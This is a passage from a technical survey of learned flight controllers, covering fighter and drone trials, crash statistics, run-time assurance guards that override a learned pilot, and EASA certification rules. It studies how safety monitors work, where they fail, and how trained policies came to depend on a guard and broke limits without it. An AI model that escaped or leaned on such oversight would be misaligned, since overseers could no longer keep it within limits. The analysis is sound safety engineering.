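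These flights still left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A did not yet include. The 27 intercepts of April 2026 added a real infrared sensor, which supplied the target's position. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the Air Force plans to add a radar next. Adding the radar will test how an agent copes when two real sensors disagree, which can't happen if it receives exact positions.

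### VENOM and Gripen E

The X-62A is a single research aircraft, so it accumulates flight hours slowly. VENOM, a programme of the US Air Force and DARPA, converts several ordinary F-16s instead. DARPA says the conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which still flies the aircraft under human control. The July 2026 announcement covers flights with a single AI agent in control, and tests with several aircraft are planned. DARPA has not published the number of flights or how often a human pilot took over. Its outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

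Sweden's trials began with combat beyond visual range. In 2025, an agent from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E, and Saab flew its own agents on the same type of aircraft in November 2026. At these distances, an agent has more time for each decision than in a dogfight, but usually has less complete information about the opponent.

Halldale writes that the trials validated the agents' combat ability under real flight conditions, but "validated" is too strong, because the report doesn't say how many flights there were, who or what the opponents were, or how often a human had to intervene. The trials do show that Saab can run a learned agent on an operational fighter instead of a specially built test aircraft. Saab is now flying its agents in a wider range of scenarios, but this will produce useful evidence about reliability only if it publishes the failures too.

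### What drone racing shows about crash rates

Racing drones provide better statistics because a crash usually destroys only the drone, so researchers can tolerate enough crashes to measure how often they happen. Their record also shows how well learned control works at the physical limits of the aircraft.

In 2022, Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift against three human champions on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. The humans had a week to practise. Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors during the races. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, by half a second. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate and two because it was slower. Collisions therefore caused losses in 8 of the 25 races, or 32%.

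Swift could not see its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of crashing. Humans also sometimes carried on after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do, and they coped better with changes in lighting.

The same experiments also provide evidence for learning. Conventional methods matched or beat Swift's policy in idealised simulations, with simple aerodynamics and exact knowledge of the drone's position. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed those conditions, the conventional methods' performance collapsed. The learned policy was both faster and more robust, so on this task the designers did not have to trade speed for robustness.

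The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 allowed no motion capture at any stage. Each drone had one camera and had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide. The Delft team's network sent commands to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. The team's drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, partly because none of them recorded a finishing time against it. The drone didn't record one in the final either.

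Bahnam and colleagues trained six networks for the event and named each after its best time in seconds. The slower ones were generally more reliable. M23 succeeded on 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and most of its failures came from hardware or from software still in development. M17, which won the main time trial, succeeded on five of seven. The accelerometer limit caused both crashes. After the team corrected for this, M17 completed all three of its remaining flights, but three flights are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63%.

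M23 had trained with more random variation than M16, the fastest network, and this may have contributed to M23's reliability. The networks also had different speed rewards and safety margins around the gates, so the results don't isolate the effect of randomisation. They do show a trade-off between speed and reliability on a fixed mission, since the faster networks crashed more even though the team, drone and track were the same.

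In a separate race with four AI drones, the Delft drone caught up with slower ones and hit one because it couldn't detect other aircraft. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a drone that used learned vision but conventional control. In races against a human, it crashed four times and the human crashed twice. Three of its crashes were collisions with the human's drone, which the conventional controller couldn't prevent because the system couldn't see its opponent.

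Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race near other drones. Their network receives each competitor's relative position and speed, and they trained it against earlier versions of itself and policies trained in other ways. They then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows the average share of each three-lap race that the pilots completed before crashing.

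| Race | AI trials | AI completion | Human trials | Human completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Two AI drones | 6 | 100% | – | – |
| Three AI drones | 9 | 100% | – | – |
| Four AI drones | 12 | 90.9% | – | – |
| One AI drone against the human | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53.3% |
| Three AI drones against the human | 12 | 91.7% | 4 | 58.3% |

Average completion understates how often drones crash, because a drone that crashes halfway still scores 50%. In the races between four AI drones, the drones missed 23 of the 252 gates across 12 trials. Each trial had 21 gates, so at least two of the 12 were not completed. In one of the mixed races, two AI drones collided and the human came second.

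Schaepper never crashed when flying alone but completed only about half the distance when racing the AI. Geles and colleagues think he took more risks because he was behind, while the learned policy kept the same safety margins whatever its position. This explanation is plausible but rests on nine races against one person. The AI drones were also usually in front, where there is less to collide with, and they received their positions from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper had only video. The races show that the policy can control a drone close to others when it knows where they are, but not how well it would do with an onboard camera.

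To get a larger sample, Geles and colleagues simulated 64,000 races between four drones with different kinds of training. Policies that had trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds a lap, and won the most races, but they failed to finish most of the races they entered. The policy trained against the most varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds, crashed far less often and had the highest completion rate, so dependability on this task required giving up very little speed. A developer who cared only about wins might still choose a policy trained alone.

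The simulations also show that such safety can depend on racing against the same opponents, or the same number of them, as in training. Four drones that had trained only with each other avoided collisions almost perfectly by taking different lines. When each raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60%. Even the best policy, which had trained in races of four, averaged only 56% completion in races of eight.

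The real races support the following limits, calculated in the same way as the rule of three but allowing for the failures that occurred:

| System | Attempts | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, racing against a human | 25 | 8 (lost to collisions) | 50% |
| Delft's M23 | 43 | 5 | 23% |
| Delft's M17 | 7 | 2 | 66% |
| Geles and colleagues' policy, flying alone | 13 | 0 | 21% |

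These limits are rough. Engineers fixed faults between some of the flights, and the tasks differ too much to rank the systems from the table. M23's 43 flights lasted about 23 seconds each, or about 16 minutes in total, with a failure roughly every three minutes. A drone that flew more gently would probably fail much less often, but nobody can calculate how much less from these races, and M23's failure rate is far above aviation's limit for even minor failures, which is one in 1,000 hours.

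### Learned control in orbit

A satellite's attitude is easier to simulate than a racing drone's flight, because there is almost no air to model. Experimenting with attitude control is also relatively safe. A satellite that points the wrong way may temporarily lose power or radio contact, but its operators can usually manage that.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a learned controller on a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard size. The network had to point a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose the orientations, and the existing control system turned the satellite to match. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a University of Würzburg experiment in which a network directly commanded a satellite's reaction wheels and magnetic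 coils.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations. They then connected a processor of the same type as the satellite's to a more detailed simulator for ten tests, and added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board for eight more. The ten processor tests revealed two faults. The network was sending new commands before the satellite had settled from the last ones, and the software was calculating the target attitudes incorrectly. Both faults came from the connection between the network and the rest of the satellite, so thousands more simple simulations might never have revealed them.

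In orbit, the controller turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept it outside the 45-degree limit. For a time the sensor pointed more than 30 degrees from its target and so missed its mission requirement, but this was the right choice given the danger to the sensor. The simulated attitude was within 5 degrees of the real one for most of the test, with the largest differences after big turns.

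Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they made the comparison afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. The comparison shows that the simulator was accurate for this manoeuvre, but a forecast made before launch would have been less exact. The published comparison also covers only one scenario and gives no failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wider "trust gap" in which operators don't trust learned controllers enough to test them much in orbit, and without those tests there is little reason to trust them more.

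### Learned recovery from upsets

Some situations are dangerous enough that a better controller could save lives even if it sometimes fails. One is an upset, an unintended departure from normal flight, such as when the nose is more than 25 degrees up or the wings are banked more than 45 degrees. Some military jets have a button that makes the aircraft recover by itself. Engineers have usually programmed this recovery by dividing the possible attitudes into regions and designing a manoeuvre for each.

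Demir and colleagues' network, which had exposed pilots to negative g, eventually learned a different manoeuvre when they ended any training run in which the force went below −2 g. When the nose was high, the network kept the aircraft upside down while it brought the nose towards the horizon, then rolled upright. This presses the pilot into the seat, whereas pushing the nose down while upright would lift the pilot out of it.

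They compared it with a conventional recovery system in a simulator of the Hürjet trainer and published the times for two starting positions:

| Start | Time to level | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing at 45°, banked 100° | Wings | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
| | Flight path | Not fully level | 8 seconds |
| Climbing at 60°, banked 30° | Wings | 12 seconds | 8 seconds |
| | Flight path | Not fully level | 10 seconds |

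Specialists who examined both systems across the full range of upsets judged the learned one better, mainly because it recovered faster. The specialists worked for Turkish Aerospace, which developed the learned system. The study doesn't report how often each system failed to recover or how much height it lost. Near the ground, an aircraft that recovers quickly can still crash if it loses too much height.

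The result still counts in favour of learning, because the network found a manoeuvre that was both faster and easier on the pilot. Engineers may not need to fly the network to benefit from it. They could try programming the manoeuvre into a conventional controller, which they already know how to certify.

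## Limiting a learned pilot with a simpler safety system

The upset-recovery network found a manoeuvre that engineers could program by hand. A learned controller can also fly the mission itself, with a hand-written program taking over only in an emergency. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A simpler, trusted monitor checks the learned controller in flight and overrides it before the aircraft breaks a stated limit. Here, "guard" means the monitor and the parts that act on its warnings.

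### How a guard works

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the architecture's parts and describes the best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16.

| Part | What it does | In Auto GCAS |
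|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Flies the mission | The human pilot |
| Monitor | Predicts whether a recovery would still work | Compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map |
| Backup controller | Flies the recovery | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g |
| Switch | Selects which command reaches the aircraft | Holds the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground |

An AI pilot would replace the human in the first row. At each step, the monitor calculates where the pilot's command would put the aircraft a moment later, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. The switch lets the command through if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup manoeuvre can still work because the monitor checked it from the aircraft's present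 state one step earlier, before allowing the command that led there.

Safety systems differ in what they do after taking control from the learned pilot. In their satellite study, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish guards that end one specific danger from guards that switch to a simpler controller able to finish the mission. If a guard returns control as soon as the danger passes, the aircraft may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its actuators. Auto GCAS avoids this by completing its recovery before it returns control.

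ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published F3269, a standard for guards on uncrewed aircraft. The first version followed the Simplex design, and the second allows guards that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guard's calculation doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose its command. Engineers therefore need the strongest evidence only for the monitor, backup and switch, which they can write and check by established methods. They can also retrain the network without repeating the safety work on the guard, although they have to gather all the evidence of the network's performance again.

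Some designers leave even the backup unverified. Instead, the monitor checks every escape route the backup proposes, and if no new route passes, the aircraft follows the last one that passed.

The safety system depends on the sensors measuring the aircraft's state correctly, the monitor's model predicting the recovery accurately, and the controls working. The learned controller must also be unable to disable the safety system, for example by using up the processing time on a processor they share.

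A guard also needs to be paired with a reasonably good controller. Suppose a learned controller would hit the ground once in 1,000 hours if left alone. A guard would have to prevent all but one in a million of those crashes to reduce the rate to once in a billion hours. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. If this means that it prevents 98% of imminent crashes, it would reduce the rate to one crash in 50,000 hours, which is still worse than the civil limit for major failures, let alone the limit for catastrophic ones. This estimate also assumes that the guard's misses are unrelated to the controller's mistakes, but a faulty height reading could cause both.

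In a 2024 interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology, NASA's Andrew Lacher described run-time assurance as an established way to keep AI within bounds. He added that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any one technology in it, so a trusted monitor alone isn't enough to make the system safe.

### Which states are recoverable

A state is recoverable if some available sequence of commands would keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. An aircraft can be within its limits now and still be in an unrecoverable state, just as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything but can't stop in time.

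Suppose an aircraft is sinking at *v* = 100 metres a second. The backup pulls up at 5 g, of which gravity cancels 1 g, leaving a net upward acceleration *a* of about 40 m/s². The aircraft stops sinking after 2.5 seconds, by which time it has lost

v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m

If the aircraft takes a second to roll its wings level and start the pull, it loses another 100 metres. The guard therefore has to act by 225 metres.

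The same calculation gives the fastest sink rate that the guard can allow at any height:

| Height | Fastest safe sink rate if recovery starts at once | With a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 63 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 100 m | 89 m/s | 58 m/s |
| 225 m | 134 m/s | 100 m/s |
| 500 m | 200 m/s | 164 m/s |

The difference between the two columns shows the useful flying that the guard forbids. An AI pilot that is already upright and ready to pull could be diving at 80 metres a second at a height of 100 metres and still recover, but the guard would have taken over well before that. The guard therefore rules out a late pull-out from an attack, or a dive towards the ground to shake off a pursuer. An opponent who knows about the guard could also force the aircraft low, because it would then make a predictable wings-level climb. The guard doesn't reduce the pilot's capability on flights that never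 require a dive near the ground.

Uncertainty makes the forbidden zone larger. If a heavy load reduced the net acceleration to 30 m/s², recovery would take 267 metres, so a guard set to act at 225 metres would respond too late. Designers add a buffer for such errors, which further reduces the usable height.

### Taking over gradually

A Simplex guard does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a formula, B(x), that gives every state *x* a safety margin. The margin is negative in every unsafe state, and the guard keeps the aircraft where it is zero or more. As Henzinger and colleagues define it, a command *u* is acceptable if

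∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here *f* describes how the aircraft moves without the command and *g* how the command changes that motion, so the first term is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks. The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

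For the sinking aircraft, leaving out the delay, the margin is its height minus the height it needs to recover: B = h − v²/(2a). If α simply equals B per second, the condition becomes

u ≥ a × (1 − B/v)

where *u* is the net upward acceleration. At 225 metres and a sink rate of 100 metres a second, B is 100, so *u* must be at least zero and the AI pilot may not steepen its descent. At 175 metres it has to pull up at 20 m/s² or more, and at 125 metres at the full 40. The guard chooses the command closest to the one the AI pilot requested that meets the condition. It steps in earlier than a switch would, but takes away less control at first.

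B is hard to find for a real aircraft, whose motion depends on many more variables than height and sink rate. Calculating the whole recoverable set then takes too much computation, so guards often simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight. The monitor developed by Henzinger and colleagues checks only the states that the system could soon reach. To give warning in time, it has to finish each check before the next sensor reading and look ahead by two reading intervals plus the time needed for recovery. With ten readings a second and a recovery that takes 3.5 seconds, it has to look ahead 3.7 seconds.

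*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of a barrier-function guard on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, the X-62A. The guard simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds how close the aircraft would come to a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share, λ, rises from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control).

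In 14 scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the jet within limits on g-force, height and horizontal position, sometimes several at once, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The tests also don't show how well the guard would limit a learned controller, because a human was flying.

### The record of Auto GCAS

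Auto GCAS has had much more operational use. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in the autumn of 2014, and according to Singletary and colleagues, the kind of crash it prevents is the leading cause of death in that aircraft.

In May 2016, an F-16 student over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. In under ten seconds the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe the incident in detail. One save isn't enough to calculate a success rate, which also depends on how often the system acted too late or not at all.

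Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order reflects how pilots react to false alarms. One said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The aircraft sinking at 100 metres a second descends 150 metres in that time, so the guard could act anywhere between 375 and 225 metres.

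The requirements to do no harm and not to interfere also mean that Auto GCAS stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a system it relies on has failed. A human pilot keeps the aircraft safe in these situations. If an AI pilot replaced the human, Auto GCAS would not protect against its errors in some of the situations where protection would be most useful. A learned controller may also come close to the ground far more often than a trained human, and so trigger Auto GCAS on flights where a human would never have needed it.

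### What guards cost in performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a guard doesn't have to make a learned controller worse at its job, as developers have long assumed it does. Their proof assumes a perfect guard, which intervenes only when a command would lead to an unrecoverable state. If a policy trains and operates with this guard, and the training method finds the best policy, the two together perform as well as the best policy that obeys the safety limits. In their simulations, guarded policies broke no limits during training and performed as well as unguarded ones or better.

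The proof compares the guarded policy only with other policies that obey the limits, so the limits themselves can still reduce performance. It also assumes a perfect guard. *FAITH* (October 2026) uses a trained network as its guard. It states that this network only approximates a perfect guard, and so claims no such guarantee for the finished controller. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guard that was safe but stricter than necessary made control worse.

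A guard can also improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested learned control of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor drone. Removing the guard made control worse on all three, and the quadrotor strayed about three times as far by one measure. The paper attributes this to the guard steering the policy towards workable behaviour in training and providing a minimum level of safety afterwards. These are small simulated tasks, but the results agree with the theory that a good guard need not reduce performance.

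### Whether policies come to depend on the guard

A policy trained only with a guard may never learn to stay safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They repeated each set-up with ten random starting points and tested every agent 100 times, with the guard on and off. The table gives the success rates for one training method and one type of guard.

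| Task | Penalty for triggering the guard in training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents came to depend on the guard while others with the same setup did not, so chance in training plays a part. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it.

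The problem can also be hard to see from success rates alone. In the two-dimensional task, unpenalised agents using a different guard docked 85% of the time with the guard and 83% without it. But the guard had been intervening on 69% of time steps, and without it the agents broke the safety limits on 67% of time steps. For penalised agents, the intervention and violation rates were both about 0.2%.

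Depending on the guard does little harm if the guard always works. But when a controller triggers the guard on most steps, the emergency backup becomes the main controller, and each extra intervention is another chance for the guard to fail. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a guard and penalising the controller for breaking safety limits. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a guard and penalising the controller for triggering it.

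*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a different approach to dependence, training its policies to avoid tactics that would trigger the guard. The method requires the same guard in training and in use. Developers can therefore change the policy without re-examining the guard, but if they change the guard, they have to retest the policy's performance.

### Correcting the learned command instead of replacing it

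Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, add a conventional correction to the learned command. Their network moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated F-18 to recover it from a spin. The correction comes from a sliding-mode controller, which combines the error in an angle, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number, *s*, and pushes *s* towards zero. The full command is

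u = u_learned + ζ × u_sliding

where ζ sets the strength of the correction. The proof of stability requires

ζε > δ + d

Here ε is the weakest push the sliding-mode controller gives, δ is the largest error the learned command can introduce, and *d* is the largest outside disturbance. Limits on the learned command keep δ finite, so in the proof the network is one more disturbance for the controller to overcome.

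In 1,000 simulated flights from random starting conditions, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) generally ended within half a degree of its 20-degree target. In a separate spin test, the network alone recovered fastest, the combined controller was almost as fast, and the sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. The correction also smoothed the network's rapid control movements and steadied a partly trained network that oscillated without it.

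The guarantee doesn't cover the time when the network flies alone. In the spin test, ζ was 1 when any of three angles was more than about 3 degrees off target, and 0 otherwise. When ζ is 0, the network flies alone and the inequality in the proof can't hold. Sayyed and Sinha chose the 3-degree threshold because they had seen only small errors near the target in training conditions, and they rely on that observation there instead of a proof. They acknowledge that all the results come from simulation with simplified actuators, and that the spin results come from a single training run. The 1,000 flights varied the starting conditions but not the aerodynamics or the wind.

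Their controller also doesn't control airspeed or flight path, which are left to settle on their own, so it could stop a spin and still let the aircraft hit the ground. A real aircraft would need another safeguard to prevent such a crash.

### When guards conflict

Two guards can conflict even when each is correct. In the barrier example, an aircraft at 175 metres had to accelerate upwards at 20 m/s² or more. If another aircraft is just above it, a traffic guard may block any upward acceleration. The aircraft could escape either danger alone, but no vertical command satisfies both guards.

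Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe two ways to guard against several dangers at once. An integrated guard handles all the dangers together and may find a solution that separate guards would miss, such as a turn, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate guards are easier to verify and upgrade, but they need another program to choose between them. One NASA-derived design deals with the most critical danger first, as human pilots do. It might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace, which may or may not be acceptable. The hard part of the safety argument is then showing that the program sets the right priorities.

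If the traffic guard had taken the aircraft's height above the ground into account, it could have acted earlier, while the aircraft still had room to go below or around the other one. Having to act earlier makes the combined forbidden zone larger than the two separate zones put together, so each added guard can reduce capability more than it would on its own.

### What a guard cannot see

A guard enforces only limits that engineers can state and the aircraft can sense. A ground guard that relies on a stored terrain map won't avoid a mast built after the survey. The guard's place in the control system also affects which limits it can enforce. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guard able to change only a spacecraft's waypoints can't directly enforce limits on speed or torque.

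A safety system that only keeps the aircraft away from the ground and within its g-limit cannot prevent poor tactics. An AI pilot can attack the wrong aircraft or return to base too early without breaking either rule. The safety system would need a formula for good tactics to prevent these mistakes, and nobody has such a formula.

A different type of monitor can sometimes warn of poor performance. On their satellite, Hobbs and colleagues also tested a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses activity inside the network to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. The watchdog's prediction began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and at about 1,250 seconds the controller stopped keeping its sensor within 30 degrees of the target. The warning was useful, but it comes from one flight and concerns a requirement that engineers could state in degrees. Training a watchdog for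 air combat would require many examples of tactics that someone had already judged good or bad.

### Claims of certifiable autonomy

Companies that sell AI pilots present guards as the way to certification. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a guard that Shield AI is developing for its Hivemind software and calls the design "certifiable". The guard sits between Hivemind and the aircraft's flight control software, and Shield AI is designing it to comply with F3269.

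Logan reports three sets of flight tests in 2025. In June, the system gave a "Pull Up" warning on a Cessna 170 approaching simulated terrain. In August, it stopped Hivemind from flying a radio-controlled aircraft into a simulated hillside. In November, on a light aircraft, it handled four types of encounter with other traffic. In a further test that month, the aircraft had traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, and it turned left and climbed. This tested the system against conflicting dangers, although a safe route was available. The system located other aircraft from the positions they broadcast, so it could not have avoided one that wasn't broadcasting. Shield AI planned to work on that next.

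These tests show that the guard can work, but Logan doesn't report the number of attempts, missed dangers or false alarms. He also writes that customers would be able to add "certified safety assurance" to their own systems by mid-2026, but he doesn't name an authority that had certified anything. Complying with a standard can support an application for certification, but the authority must decide whether to grant it.

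The reports on the research flights have a similar gap. Singletary and colleagues tested their guard on a human pilot, and Hobbs and colleagues left their satellite's guard results for a later paper. None of these reports gives the number of a learned controller's dangerous commands that the guard caught or missed in flight, which is the figure that matters most for an AI pilot.

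## What civil aviation regulators will approve

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, set requirements for AI that depend on what the software does and how much harm its failure could cause. So far, they have mainly been willing to consider learned software whose weights are frozen, whose failure would do limited harm and whose users remain in charge. An AI pilot that flew passengers on its own could meet only the first of these conditions.

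### Authority and harm

EASA (2026) described its four levels of AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The levels depend on how much the system does without a person. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, explains how the agency subdivides the levels. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Example |
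|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Cleaning up sensor data |
| 1A | Sharpens what the human perceives | Makes every decision | Highlighting a runway in haze |
| 1B | Helps the human choose | Makes every decision | Suggesting a cruising height |
| 2A | Acts to help the human reach a goal | Supervises and can override | Taxiing along the pilot's chosen route |
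| 2B | Works with the human towards a shared goal | Supervises and can override | Sharing the work of an approach |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted | Cargo flight with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part | The same flight with no supervisor |

These levels measure how much authority a system has, not how much harm it could do. A level 1 system, which only gives advice, could cause a collision if the crew follows wrong advice to climb, while a level 3 drone inspecting an empty field may be unable to hurt anyone. EASA therefore also uses the design assurance levels, which run from A for catastrophic failures down to E, and asks for more evidence as either the authority or the possible harm increases.

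EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further, arguing in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That would rule out level 2 as well as level 3 in such work. The association has an obvious interest in keeping pilots in charge, but its objection to software whose decisions nobody can follow is the same traceability problem.

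### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. One worked example in its 2024 guidance is a visual landing system, and a network that finds the runway in camera images illustrates the process.

The engineers first state what the network has to do and in what conditions, such as finding the runway from three miles away in daylight. They collect images that represent those conditions, check the labels and set some images aside for testing. Then they train the network and measure how well it performs on the images they set aside. They convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may use different software and less precise arithmetic. They have to show that the conversion didn't make the network perform worse, and finally test the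 installed version against the original requirements.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, sets out the main objectives in EASA's guidance. All three work for companies that build aircraft or their equipment.

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define and verify the quality of the data, including the labels |
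| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose suitable performance measures and meet them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
| LM-04 | Put a number on how well the network generalises to new data |
| LM-06 | Show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it |

LM-04 is difficult to meet in a useful way. Mathematicians can put a limit on the gap between a network's error rate on its training data and its true error rate. In one of the simplest versions, if the weights take up b bits and the network learned from n independent examples, then with 95% confidence the gap is at most

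√((b × ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

One of the small ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, so b is about 416,000. With a million training examples, the formula allows a gap of 38 percentage points, and reducing the gap to one point would take 1.4 billion examples. More sophisticated bounds can be tighter. Fresh test data helps far more, because engineers can set b to zero if the test images played no part in choosing the weights. With 10,000 such images, the true error rate is at most 1.2 points above the measured one.

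That could be good enough for an advisory system, but it falls far short of the strictest aviation limits. It also holds only if the test images represent what the camera will see. Christensen and colleagues point out that EASA also wants evidence that the network is stable throughout its operational design domain, including under rare combinations of conditions, and that statistical testing alone can't provide it.

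EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. According to the blog, EASA treats the stated operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can't trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred within conditions for which they have evidence. The description of those conditions is therefore one of the most important documents in the safety case. Yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to write this description, and proposes its own format.

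### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires EASA to align its aviation rules with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. It covers levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). EASA left reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical AI systems can be, and that safety-related systems may not continue learning in operation. Developers can retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

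The rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

EASA sets out its thinking on AI pilots in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released on 3 June 2026. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stated knowledge) and level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. Developers can use the paper to see what evidence EASA is likely to want. It isn't law, but EASA can apply its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

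Reinforcement learning needs different guidance because it has no fixed set of labelled examples. When engineers train a network to find runways, they can check whether each label is right. When they train a policy to fly, the simulator generates the data, the reward replaces the labels, and the situations in the data change as the policy improves. They would have to justify the simulator and the reward instead. They could avoid the term "reinforcement learning" by recording the policy's choices and training a second network to copy them, which is supervised learning. But they would then have to show that the recorded choices were correct, which is the same problem.

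For level 3, the blog describes two substitutes for continuous human supervision. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. This depends on the system detecting that something is wrong, which the Stuttgart LED classifier failed to do when connected to motors. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the AI instead of a person. A hand-written monitor would have the same blind spots as the guards on experimental aircraft, and a learned one would need its own evidence of dependability.

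The blog also describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". Certification traditionally assesses the effects of a system's failure and gives no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system's required assurance level could be reduced by one if its developers show that it makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum. A learned upset-recovery system might benefit, since it could save more aircraft than it endangers, but it might be excluded if it could itself cause a fatal crash.

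Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any AI systems at level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at level 3B before 2050.

### The industry standard

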